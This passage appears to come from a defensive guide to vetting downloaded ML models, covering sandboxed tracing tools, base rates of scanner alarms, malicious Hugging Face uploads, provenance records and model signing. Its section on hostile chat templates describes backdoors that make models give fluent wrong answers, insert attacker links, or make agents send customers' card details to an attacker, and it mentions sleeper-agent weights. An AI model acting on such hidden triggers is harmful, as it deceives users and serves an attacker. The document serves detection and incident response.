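The simulator can't supply the attacker's next program. When privacy-filter requested its stealer, a simulator would have returned a harmless stand-in file, which would have stopped the attack, but it would also have recorded the address. The analyst could then use a fetcher to download the real file as plain bytes and place it in the simulator for a second run. Contacting the attacker's server may reveal that someone is investigating, so the analyst should clear the download with the incident team first.

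The network simulator can run inside the virtual machine but outside the sample's container, connected to the container by a virtual link. This gives the sample a network that appears to work but ends inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine doesn't need a network card for this, so the host isn't exposed to flaws like PwnEscape.

A real connection reveals the most because a simulator can't reproduce what a human attacker would type next. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* examines a model that gave its author remote control of any machine that loaded it. Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* reports that the researchers loaded the model on a decoy machine with fake secrets to see what the attacker would do.

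The sample may attack someone else from the analyst's network, so a real connection should run over a separate line with no route to the organisation's systems, reach only a short list of permitted destinations, and have limits on time and data. The machine should contain only decoys, and someone should be watching and ready to disconnect it.

| Method | What the analyst can see | Main risk or limit | Best use |
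|---|---|---|---|
| Full denial | Steps before the first connection, and the failed attempt | Later steps may never run | Every model |
| Simulated internet | The contents of requests and uploads | The sample may detect the imitation, and the next program is missing | Models on hold |
| Monitored, filtered connection | Real downloads and the attacker's commands | Harm to others, a warning to the attacker, leaked data | Incident response and research |

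Most triage should use only full denial. A simulator takes more time to set up, but it is safe enough to use whenever responders need to explain an attempted connection. The case for a real connection is strong only when responders have a question that neither full denial nor a simulator can answer, such as what an attacker sent to machines that are already infected.

### What to log at the boundary

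The analyst should record every attempted lookup and connection, including those that failed. A useful entry contains:

- the time in UTC, the sample's digest and an identifier for the environment
- the process, its command line and the process that started it
- the name it looked up, or the address, port and protocol it tried to use
- whether the attempt was blocked, simulated or allowed, and how many bytes moved

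No single tool is likely to record the process, destination and hostname for a blocked connection. A firewall log records the destination but usually not the process. To find the process, the analyst can match the log by time and port number to a system call record, which may lack the destination's hostname. Kubernetes network policies can't log blocked connections, so a cluster needs another tool for that.

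A sandbox with no network interface other than loopback has no boundary traffic to capture, so the system call record is the main evidence of attempted connections. On Linux, a program in such a sandbox may fail before it sends its DNS query, and the record then shows a failed connection without the name the program was trying to look up. The analyst can get the name by setting the sandbox's DNS server to the loopback address and running a small program there that logs and refuses each query. The log should be stored where the sample can't change it.

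A log may be empty because the sample made no attempts to reach the network or because the logging failed. To tell these apart, the analyst can make one harmless lookup of a unique name before each sample loads. If that name is missing from the log afterwards, the run counts as "hold".

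## What does watching a model load and run reveal, and what does it miss?

A full record of system calls shows which files the code opens and which programs it starts, as well as its network attempts, so it can expose an attack that static scanners have no rule for. In recent tests, the best tools that monitor system calls raised few or no false alarms. A run without an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because some attacks need conditions that the sandbox lacks and others cause no unusual system calls.

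### Thousands of calls from one load

Hostile code has to use system calls to read a file, open a connection or start a program, whatever format it arrived in. A pickle and a Keras layer that steal the same SSH key must both open the key file. The usual Linux tool for tracing these calls, strace, pauses the program at each one and records the call's name, arguments and result. A newer method, eBPF, records the calls with small programs that run inside the kernel, which is faster and harder for the sample to notice.

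The hard part is working out what caused each system call. Ali and Case (2026) explain in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that a single torch.load can produce thousands of system calls as PyTorch reads its own files, loads libraries and sets up the graphics processor. Hostile code may add only a few.

Some harmless calls also look suspicious. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) traces one false alarm to a Hugging Face library that the model needed. Importing the library triggered a routine network check, which opened a socket.

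An analyst can avoid much of this noise by importing every library and setting up the hardware before recording starts. RE-MOAT, a tool by Digregorio and colleagues, does this and then sends one signal just before the load and another just after it. The tracer keeps only the calls made between the two signals.

### ModelTracer and DynaHug

ModelTracer, which Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli published in 2024, combines strace with a record of Python function calls. It looks for a short list of suspicious events, such as opening a connection, starting a program or changing a file's permissions. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models it flagged in the original study were false alarms.

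That figure is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless models that caused an alarm. When Digregorio and colleagues retested ModelTracer, it raised one false alarm on 254 harmless models, a rate of 0.4%. Even at a rate this low, most alarms are false when nearly every model is harmless. ModelTracer also missed 38 of 80 malicious models in the retest, partly because its list is so short.

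*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, April 2026) replaces the list with a classifier trained on harmless models. Its tool, DynaHug, loads the roughly 2,000 most-liked models for one task, such as text generation, and counts how often each system call occurs. It then flags any model whose counts look unusual.

In its developers' own test, DynaHug raised one false alarm on 2,025 harmless text-generation models and caught all 25 real malicious ones. It also caught 1,986 of 2,000 models that the developers had made by inserting hostile code into harmless files.

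The result didn't hold in another laboratory. Ali and Case ran DynaHug on 336 files from the *PickleBall* study, and it flagged every one, including all 252 harmless files. They attribute this to the training data, which came only from text-generation models, whereas the test files covered many tasks and libraries. In a later test, DynaHug gave every file the same confidence score, which suggests a broader mismatch. Nambiar and colleagues themselves note that strace's output varies with the software environment and the hardware. Anyone who wants to use DynaHug should therefore train it in the sandbox where they will run it.

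Counting calls also discards their arguments. Opening config.json and opening an SSH key each add one to the same total.

### How ModelShield connects a call to a model

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, keeps the arguments and labels each call with the operation that was under way.

1. It works out the file's format, chooses one of five ready-made Python environments and creates an input of the right kind, such as a random image or a sequence of tokens. It supports 36 formats.
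2. It replaces the framework's loading and inference functions with wrappers. When a script calls torch.load, the wrapper writes an identifier and the current phase into a table that the kernel can read. It then calls the real function.
3. At each system call, an eBPF program looks up the current thread in the table and adds the identifier to the record. It also saves the file path or network address, because these may be impossible to recover later.
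4. If the thread starts another thread or process, ModelShield copies the identifier to it. It also keeps a family tree of processes, so that it can assign calls that it recorded before the copy was ready.
5. A classifier compares the calls from each phase with 195 patterns of hostile behaviour.

Most patterns are sequences of steps, such as opening an SSH key file, reading it, connecting to an outside address and sending data, which together match the theft of a key. The steps must also be related, because otherwise a harmless model that read a system file and later downloaded its weights would match. ModelShield therefore checks that the model read the file it had just opened and sent data through the socket it had just connected. It also compares the number of bytes read and sent, allowing for common encodings such as Base64, which turns a 3,000-byte file into about 4,000 bytes.

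Theft of sensitive information is the largest of the eight groups, with 83 patterns. The others are system manipulation (34), persistent backdoors (21), remote control (16), malicious code execution (15), privilege escalation (11), ransomware (8) and cryptocurrency mining (7).

The labels only partly establish where a call came from, because PyTorch's own calls during a load get the same identifier as calls from a hostile pickle. Telling them apart still depends on the patterns, which can miss behaviour that nobody has described yet. Ali and Case looked for such gaps by giving GPT-5.5 the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one more malicious model, which led to a new pattern, but it also raised false alarms.

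RE-MOAT instead lists what a model is expected to do and treats anything else as suspicious. Digregorio and colleagues ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new kind of action by hand. The resulting allowlists contain only 27 different entries, covering loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and inference in TensorFlow. This approach should cope better with new attacks, but a framework update could cause false alarms until someone revises the lists.

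An allowlist also suits a sandbox without a network, because many of ModelShield's theft patterns end with a successful transmission and so can't be completed there.

### Results on known files

Ali and Case compared seven tools on the *PickleBall* files. ModelAudit, which is new here, is a static scanner that supports many formats.

| Tool | Caught, of 84 malicious | Missed | False alarms, of 252 harmless | Median time per model |
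|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 0 | 51 | Not measured |
| ModelScan | 75 | 9 | 16 | 2.3 seconds |
| Picklescan | 79 | 5 | 16 | 0.07 seconds |
| Fickling | 2 | 82 | 252 | 0.06 seconds |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 2 | 91 | 2.5 seconds |
| DynaHug | 84 | 0 | 252 | 3.5 seconds |
| ModelShield | 47 | 37 | 0 | 12.3 seconds |

ModelShield was the only tool that raised no false alarms, but it missed more malicious files than any other tool except Fickling. Fickling's score is a poor measure of its rules because it couldn't unpack PyTorch archives in this test. When Digregorio and colleagues used Fickling's protected loading mode on nearly the same files, it missed no malicious files but refused to load 96 of 254 harmless models.

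The 37 files that ModelShield missed fall into four groups:

- Twenty-three ran but did nothing harmful. Sixteen of them only printed a message, and four wrote harmless files.
- Nine needed something that the test environment lacked. Five required extra Python packages, and ModelShield caught all five once Ali and Case had installed them. The other four were written for Windows.
- Four were broken or referred to a missing file.
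- One contained no hostile code and had the wrong label.

Without the harmless, broken and mislabelled files, 56 remain. ModelShield caught 47 of these at first and 52 (93%) with the extra packages. This is a fairer measure of how well it detects actual damage. For triage, the lower score that includes the harmless files still matters, because a pickle that only prints a message still runs code and should not be admitted.

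Digregorio and colleagues also found the mislabelled file, and reclassified another 21 files as harmless because those files couldn't damage the computer. RE-MOAT made no errors on 334 files with these labels, but missed 21 of 80 with the original ones. All of its misses are therefore due to the choice of label, and detection rates are hard to compare without checking what each study counts as malicious.

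Ali and Case also tested 29 published ways of getting past scanners, and ModelShield detected all of them. Fifteen used a less familiar function to run code, ten used unusual packaging or loading paths, and four misused ordinary TensorFlow operations. Of the 25 attacks in the first two groups, ModelScan detected 9, Picklescan 14, Fickling 18 and ModelAudit 19. ModelScan and ModelAudit also flagged some of the TensorFlow attacks, but Ali and Case didn't count these because the scanners gave the same warnings for harmless models.

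This perfect score is less impressive than it seems because the 25 non-TensorFlow samples delivered their code in different ways but all tried to read an SSH key, which is behaviour that ModelShield looks for. The test does show that changing the packaging alone is a poor way to hide from a tracer.

### A scan of 145,000 models

Ali and Case then scanned 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from the Chinese hub ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Twenty-two acted during loading and 19 only during execution, so a test that stopped after loading would have missed nearly half of them.

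Of the 41 models that ModelShield had found, Hugging Face's scanners had flagged only six in full and one in part. ModelScan detected 12, Picklescan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. The comparison favours ModelShield because the set contains only models it had found.

Most of the 41 were probably not meant to harm anyone. At least 31 have "bypass" or "poc", short for proof of concept, in their names, and nine came from one account. Ali and Case describe only two as real malware. Twenty-nine of the 41 were still on the hub in September.

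ModelShield finished 90% of its scans within 35.5 seconds, and one copy can process about 4,856 models a day. It skips files over 5 GB and stops a scan after 300 seconds. It takes longer than a static scanner, which matters to a hub with millions of models but hardly matters to an analyst who examines a few a week.

### How many alarms would be real?

The hub scan found 41 malicious models among 105,000, a rough base rate of 3.9 per 10,000. A batch of 10,000 models would therefore contain about 4 malicious models and 9,996 harmless ones. Applying the error rates from the *PickleBall* files to that batch gives the expected number of alarms.

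Picklescan caught 79 of 84 malicious files (94%), so it should catch about 3.7 of the 3.9 malicious models. It also flagged 16 of 252 harmless files (6.3%), a rate that would produce about 635 false alarms. ModelShield caught 56% of the malicious files, so it should catch about 2.2 of the malicious models, and it raised no false alarms.

However, finding no false alarms in 252 files is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 1.2%. If the true rate is p and the files are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − p)^252, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. At that rate, 9,996 harmless models would produce about 120 false alarms.

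| Per 10,000 models | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | 3.7 | 635 | About 1 in 174 |
| ModelShield, as observed | 2.2 | 0 | Certain |
| ModelShield, at a 1.2% false alarm rate | 2.2 | 120 | About 1 in 56 |

A count of false alarms from the large scan would have narrowed this range, but the ModelShield paper doesn't give one. The RE-MOAT paper reports that its tool flagged 23 of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face, and that manual checks confirmed all 23 were malicious, so there were no false alarms. The same calculation puts the tool's false alarm rate below about 0.4 per 10,000. The share of malicious files, 2.9 per 10,000, is close to Ali and Case's figure.

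Ali and Case checked 10,000 models directly. The static scanners together flagged 565, of which 8 were malicious. At ten minutes each, the 557 false alarms would take one analyst more than two working weeks to review. ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious files. It missed two files that crashed the framework before any hostile code ran, and one that read a sensitive file but did nothing further.

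This check also suggests that the *PickleBall* files are harder for scanners than those in a normal queue. ModelAudit alone flagged 36% of the harmless test files, while all the static scanners together flagged under 6% of the 10,000 models. A quarter of the test files were malicious, compared with a tiny fraction on the hub, and many of the attacks were old enough that scanner developers could have added rules for them. The test also covered only pickle-based files.

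An organisation's queue will differ from both. Its staff may mostly request well-known models, which should lower the base rate, but an attacker targeting the organisation would raise it. If only the two confirmed pieces of real malware count, the rate on Hugging Face falls to about one in 52,500.

A scanner alarm is usually a reason to hold a file, and hostile behaviour in a trace is a reason to reject it. A run that shows no hostile behaviour changes the odds much less. If about 1 in 2,600 models is malicious and test runs detect 56% of those, such a run lowers the chance that a model is malicious to about 1 in 5,800.

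### Two malicious uploads

The repository LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model appeared on Hugging Face on March 27, 2026, presented as a version of the Chinese language model Qwen2. The advisory *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the expected size of the weights as about 300 MB. The actual file was 10,240 bytes and contained a pickle that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

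The hub's scanners either reported no issue or hadn't finished. The attacker had used an old PyTorch archive format that PyTorch could still load but many scanners couldn't unpack. Researchers had already described this trick, but Ali and Case know of no earlier use of it in a real attack. The size check used in static inspection would have exposed the file at once.

ModelShield followed the attack through four processes. Python loaded the file and started a shell, which started further processes, the last of which tried to reach a server in Singapore. Because an identifier passed from each process to the next, the record linked the attempted connection to the original load.

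The repository had 108 downloads by March 30, when the researchers reported it. Nobody knows how many people loaded the file, and some downloads may have come from automated scanners. Hugging Face removed the repository within two days. According to the advisory, anyone who loaded the file should treat the computer as compromised and replace the credentials on it.

The second case, cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, imitated an adapter for a larger model. According to *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026), opening the fake adapter's two weight files with torch.load ran code that started a shell, looked up the user's and computer's names, read the list of user accounts and collected the environment variables. The code then made encrypted connections to four outside addresses.

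Ali and Case conclude that the code sent out the data it had collected, while Ali wrote in an earlier report that it may have. The earlier wording is safer because a record of an encrypted connection doesn't by itself show what passed through it. The word "test" in the name leaves some doubt about the uploader's purpose, though a victim's data would have been at risk either way. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository when Ali reported it on May 5, but it was still available in September.

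### What a quiet run can't rule out

A model that needs a missing package may stop before its hostile code runs. Digregorio and colleagues excluded 10,815 of 88,789 files, about 12%, for this reason. An analyst should hold such a model, check the missing package, install it in a new image, and repeat the run.

A loader's protections can hide what a file would do. PyTorch's weights-only setting may stop a malicious pickle at the first forbidden function, leaving the analyst little to observe. RE-MOAT turned such protections off for its tests, and ModelShield used PyTorch 2.4.0 and 1.13.1, which predate weights-only loading as the default. In triage, the analyst can load the file once with production's settings and again, in a fresh environment, with the restrictions off.

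Code written for another operating system usually fails on Linux. Static inspection may reveal such code, for instance when a pickle imports nt, Python's internal Windows module. The analyst then needs a Windows virtual machine to see the rest of what the code does.

Some code may run only on a certain date, with a particular input or when a graphics processor is present. ModelShield's short runs with made-up inputs may never meet the condition. A longer run with varied inputs helps, but no analyst can test every condition. Static inspection has an advantage here because dormant code is still in the file.

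Other code may check whether someone is watching. Digregorio and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no model file in circulation that did this, but the program that Open-OSS/privacy-filter downloaded in May already checked for sandboxes and virtual machines.

### Hostile chat templates

A tracer also misses hidden instructions in a chat template. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how well such instructions work by changing the templates of 18 models from seven families, but not their weights. A trigger phrase in the user's message then made the template add a hidden instruction.

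In one experiment, the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger, and 15% with the altered template and the trigger. The altered template alone, or the trigger alone, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

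The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model replied that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because without the trigger the altered template produced exactly the same text as the original.

In a second experiment, the models were instructed to include an attacker's web address in their answers. On average, they included it in 90% of answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without the trigger. Results varied little across four programs for running models.

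The danger is greater when a model can take actions. In AgentDojo, a standard test of AI agents, the altered templates made two models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of attempts, and a third model in 19%. In a separate demonstration, a web-browsing agent sent a customer's card details to the attacker in all four trials and then completed the purchase normally. Such an agent's system calls could look like those it makes during ordinary work.

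Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the altered model that the researchers documented, but comparing its template with the publisher's would still expose the change. Fogel and colleagues also suggest searching automatically for templates that loop through the messages, test the user's words and then insert an instruction. This search would have caught both altered files they checked, but an attacker could disguise the pattern.

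Reviewing every template may be practical. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 different templates. An organisation that keeps the digests of templates it has reviewed would need to read only the new ones.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

An attacker who can train a model may put a similar trigger into its weights. Fogel and colleagues describe Virtual Prompt Injection, in which the trigger makes the model act as if its input contained an extra instruction. They also cite work on "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behaviour survived later safety training.

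None of the tools in this section can find a backdoor of this kind. It causes no unusual system calls, because a triggered answer uses the same arithmetic as any other. RE-MOAT's developers explicitly exclude attacks on a model's predictions, and ModelShield has no patterns for them. In their comparison of attacks, Fogel and colleagues say that training-time poisoning can pass hub scans too.

Testers also can't try every possible trigger. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries allows about 127 trillion three-entry sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take around 4,000 years. A tester can start with likely phrases, and a backdoor may respond to more than one wording, but a clean result covers only the inputs tested.

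The analyst can at least compare the weights' digest with the original publisher's to check whether someone altered them after publication. A GGUF conversion will have a different digest even if nobody tampered with it, so it is safer to fetch the original weights and convert them in the sandbox. A matching digest doesn't rule out a backdoor that the publisher trained in, deliberately or by using poisoned data. Where that risk matters, the organisation has to choose a publisher it trusts and limit what the model can do without a person's approval.

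## What should be recorded about where the file came from?

On November 22 and 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account called Mir2k uploaded two language models as GGUF files, each with a Windows program hidden after the weights. The chat templates were clean at first, but on November 26 the uploader replaced them, and the models' replies then encouraged users to start the hidden program. An organisation that recorded only a model's name can't tell which version it received. The revision and the file digests would identify it.

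### The Mir2k and timdedid models

The hidden program, ollie, is a remote access trojan, which gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. It steals passwords saved in browsers, records keystrokes and the screen, and mines cryptocurrency when the machine is idle. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, adds that the trojan checks for virtual machines and analysis tools before continuing.

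Loading the model doesn't start ollie, because someone has to extract it from the file first. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language, that extracted and started ollie if the user ran it. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker switching on a template days after planting the program.

According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the uploader changed each template twice on November 26. Faisal puts the two changes about nine hours apart. Each model therefore existed in at least three versions, all containing the hidden program.

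| When an organisation fetched the file | Template | What a responder should assume |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first change | Clean | The model did not prompt anyone to start ollie |
| Between the two changes | The command looks for the model at a fixed place in the Downloads folder | At risk if the file was there and a user ran the command |
| After the second change | The command searches the user's whole profile | At risk if a user ran the command |

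The download date doesn't distinguish these versions, because all three were available on November 26. An exact time would help only alongside the repository's history, which users can no longer see. But each version has a different SHA-256 digest, because a GGUF file contains its template. A responder who searches for one version's digest will therefore miss the other two.

A responder can check a machine where ollie may have run for a folder called `ollie` in the user's application data and a file called `d.exe` in the temporary folder. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) warns that finding neither doesn't prove the machine is clean. It also advises disconnecting the computer from the network and leaving the process running, because ending it crashes Windows.

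Düzgün's report also covers the timdedid models, whose templates contain a false instruction for AI agents. The trigger phrase is "What is", which appears in many harmless questions. The account published one file under three names on Hugging Face and a copy under a fourth name in Ollama's public library. KIberblick found the Ollama copy still available on November 29, with 173 downloads. It identified the file without downloading it by requesting the manifest, which lists a model's files and their digests. The model file's digest matched that of the malicious file.

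Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, reading 572,184 chat templates without running them. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day, including 1,946 of Mir2k's models. The figures don't support the report title's claim of more than 2,400 victims, and nobody knows how many computers ollie infected. The hub counts downloads rather than people, and neither downloading nor loading the files starts the attack. Some of the Mir2k downloads also came before the templates changed.

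All five repositories were still online on November 27. Faisal reports that by November 28 Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy, and that the download count had reached 2,807. KIberblick confirmed through the hub's API on November 29 that all five were disabled.

### The fields of a provenance record

A provenance record states where a file came from, which revision it was, and who fetched it and when. The fetcher should write this record, because a hostile file could tamper with a record kept in the analyser. The fetcher first looks up the repository's current revision on the hub, then downloads that exact revision and computes the digests. If it downloaded whatever was current and looked up the revision afterwards, the publisher could change the files in between.

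| Field | Question it answers | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Which hub and repository supplied the file? | The full address, including any mirror |
| Publisher's account | Who uploaded it? | The displayed name and a permanent identifier, if the hub provides one |
| Revision | Which state of the repository was it? | The full commit hash |
| Digest and size of every file | Which exact bytes arrived? | SHA-256 and the size in bytes |
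| Fetch time | When did the file enter the organisation? | Start and end, in UTC |
| Fetched by | Who asked for it, and which service downloaded it? | Both the person and the service account |
| Licence | Which terms applied on that day? | The licence's name and a copy of its text |
| Claimed parent model | Which model does the publisher say this one comes from? | The parent's name and revision, marked as a claim until someone checks it |
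| Signature result | Did anyone sign the files, and who? | The signer's identity and the outcome of the check |

On Hugging Face, a revision is a Git commit, and its hash identifies the state of the whole repository. The University of Oxford's checklist also allows a release tag, but a publisher can move a tag to another commit, so the hash is safer. The checklist rightly warns against references such as "latest" in production. If a Mir2k model were recorded only as "latest", the record would not show which of the three versions was fetched.

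Account names can change too, as happened with the credential stealer that JFrog reported. A responder who has only the old name may not find the account's later uploads.

A repository's name and description are also weak evidence of who is behind it. HiddenLayer found that the uploader of Open-OSS/privacy-filter had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word. Mir2k had set up 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to appear, such as Qwen4-27B. KIberblick therefore recommends starting from the link on the developer's website instead of searching the hub for a name. The analyst can record which of these routes led to the repository.

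Many uploads are conversions or altered versions of a well-known model. Recording the claimed parent's exact revision lets the analyst fetch the original and compare the templates and configuration. A responder may otherwise have to guess which of several releases the uploader started from.

The record should include the licence text, which may disappear with the repository. The licence seldom helps to investigate an intrusion, but someone may later need it to show that the organisation was allowed to use the model. The record should also include the file's exact size. With the size and the header of a GGUF file, a responder can repeat the end-of-data check without the rest of the file.

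When a field has no value, for instance because the publisher names no parent, the fetcher should write "unknown" instead of leaving it blank. A responder can then tell missing information from a check that nobody made.

### Keeping the original files

Hubs remove malicious repositories, often quickly. Hugging Face disabled the Mir2k models within about a day of Düzgün's report, and the 13 repositories in the JFrog case on the day the first one appeared. This protects other users, but a responder who starts work months later can no longer download the file, read its template or compare revisions, even with the commit hash. Part of the timdedid attack is already lost in this way. Düzgün could not recover the script that agents were meant to download from a hacked website, so what it did is unknown.

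An organisation should therefore keep the exact bytes that the fetcher received, including those of rejected models. It should follow KIberblick, which advises companies to delete nothing until they know whether they need the file as evidence. ThreatRoundup tells people who downloaded any of the five models to delete them, but that makes sense only for someone at home. The University of Oxford recommends discarding a file whose checksum doesn't match the original's, but the analyst should first move that copy into evidence storage because it may be the only trace of tampering.

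A cleaned copy, such as the one gguf-radar produces, can't replace the original file because it has a different digest and lacks the part a responder most needs to study.

The storage itself needs a few precautions:

- Keep it apart from every folder, cache and internal registry from which software loads models.
- Let only a few responders read the files, log each access, and let nobody change a file or delete it early.
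- Name each file by its digest. Two identical downloads then take up the space of one.
- Put the files in an encrypted archive, so that antivirus software doesn't remove them and nobody opens one by accident. The record should give the digest of the original file as well as the archive's.

Storing the original files takes a moderate amount of space for most organisations. Faisal reports a total of 2.56 petabytes for the 226,310 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, an average of about 11.3 GB each. A team that examines five such repositories a week would add about 2.9 terabytes a year. Very large models such as BLOOM would add much more. If space runs short, the team can keep every small file and delete weights only if it controls another copy with the same digest. It should keep the originals while the model is in use and for some time afterwards.

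### Model signatures

A digest can show that two files are identical, but not who published them. Model signing connects the digests to an identity. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file in the model, including the configuration and tokenizer, and puts them all in one list.
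2. It signs the list with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, which leaves the model files unchanged.
3. The recipient's software checks the signature, computes the digests again and compares them with the list. One changed byte in any listed file makes the check fail.

A single list prevents someone from combining genuine files from different releases. The analyst should also look for files that aren't on the list, because a hostile Python file could sit beside correctly signed weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests that hubs could reject such additions. It also recommends checking the signature after the download and again just before loading, because someone could alter the files in between.

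Publishers can sign models with an ordinary long-lived key, but anyone who steals the key can then sign as the publisher. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, removes the need for such a key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is tied to that account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate and signature then go into a log, where a company can notice a model that an insider released in its name. Nobody can remove entries from the log, but the company has to monitor it, as the documentation for the signing library, *model-signing 1.1.1*, asks publishers to do. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a model, and the log only makes this easier to discover.

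A valid signature shows who published a file but does not show that the file is harmless. Mir2k's owner could have signed all three versions of each model, and all of them would have passed a check against that owner's identity. Signatures are more useful for detecting impersonation. The uploader of Open-OSS/privacy-filter could not have produced a signature from OpenAI's account, but users could have detected the imitation this way only if they knew that OpenAI signed its release and which account it used. The analyst should get the expected identity from the publisher's website or documentation, not from the repository under examination.

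A record of a signature check needs more than the word "valid". It should give the signer's identity, the service that vouched for it, the time of the check, and whether this was the identity the analyst expected. It should also distinguish between "unsigned", "not checked" and "failed". A failed check is a reason to hold the model, but a missing signature is not, because signing is still uncommon.

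NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, reports that Google's hub Kaggle is adopting it too. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3 of its signing product list model signing only as a technology preview, meaning customers can try it before Red Hat fully supports it.

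Hugging Face has long supported a different method, which lets uploaders sign individual Git commits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found such signatures in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that the hub didn't publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own "verified" mark. Both studies predate OMS and may understate signing today, but an analyst should still expect most public models to be unsigned.

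### SLSA provenance

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a file was built. SLSA provenance is an attestation, a signed statement tied to the file's digest. It names the service that built the file, the instructions the service followed and the inputs it used. Build level 1 requires only that this information exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

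For model files, provenance is most useful in conversions, where digests alone can't match a GGUF copy to the original weights. It could record that a particular script converted the original publisher's weights, identified by digest, into this GGUF file. If the build service is trustworthy, a matching digest shows that nobody appended a program to the file after the build. Someone still has to read the script, because the service would also run a malicious one.

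Training is harder to describe than conversion, since it may involve weeks on many machines and data that the publisher won't disclose. CoSAI places this kind of provenance at the highest of its three maturity levels. In September 2025, signed provenance was still only planned for future versions of the OMS software. An analyst is therefore unlikely to find it with a model from an unknown uploader, where it would be most useful.

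### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models, the models they were derived from, training data and licences. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which has covered machine learning models since version 1.5, and SPDX, which has covered them since version 3.0.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out voluntary minimum elements for AI systems. Thirteen of them describe each model, including its producer, version, licence, digest, parent model and an identifier, which may be a commit hash.

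On July 29, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* says the new list replaces a US list from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI. Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, says the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM from manufacturers of products with digital elements.

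A bill of materials is only as reliable as the information that goes into it. The G7 guidance distinguishes the model's producer from the bill's author, who may be someone else. An author with no inside knowledge of the model can do little more than copy the publisher's claims into a standard format. A signature on the bill shows who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since, but the claims may still be wrong.

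Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much information is available to copy. They generated a CycloneDX bill of materials for each of the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads, using a free tool from the security organisation OWASP. Every bill had the fields that the format requires, but meaningful descriptions and details of limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were mostly thin or missing. The researchers made the bills themselves, so the study doesn't show how many publishers provide one. They also measured only whether a field had content and didn't check that the content was true.

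The Mir2k models show how little a hostile publisher has to fear from honest paperwork.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What a Mir2k model could have had |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | These are the same bytes as before | A correct digest for each version |
| OMS signature | This identity signed these files | A valid signature from the uploader's own account |
| SLSA provenance | This service built the file from these inputs | A true account of a script that appended ollie |
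| AI bill of materials | The bill's author declares these facts | A complete bill that doesn't mention ollie |

A bill of materials also can't replace the organisation's own provenance record, because its author doesn't know who will fetch the model or when. If a model comes with a bill of materials, whoever fetches the model should save the bill with the other original files. The analyst can then compare its digests with those of the files that arrived, and treat the rest as the author's claims.

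## What should be recorded about the analysis and the approval?

The note "scanned, clean" is nearly useless to a responder six months later, because the same scanner can produce different results for the same file. In *PoC for Huntr Report*, an undated bug report, a researcher ran ModelScan 0.8.8 twice on one malicious file. With version 2.2.0 of NumPy, the Python array library, ModelScan reported a critical issue, but with version 2.4.6 it printed "No issues found".

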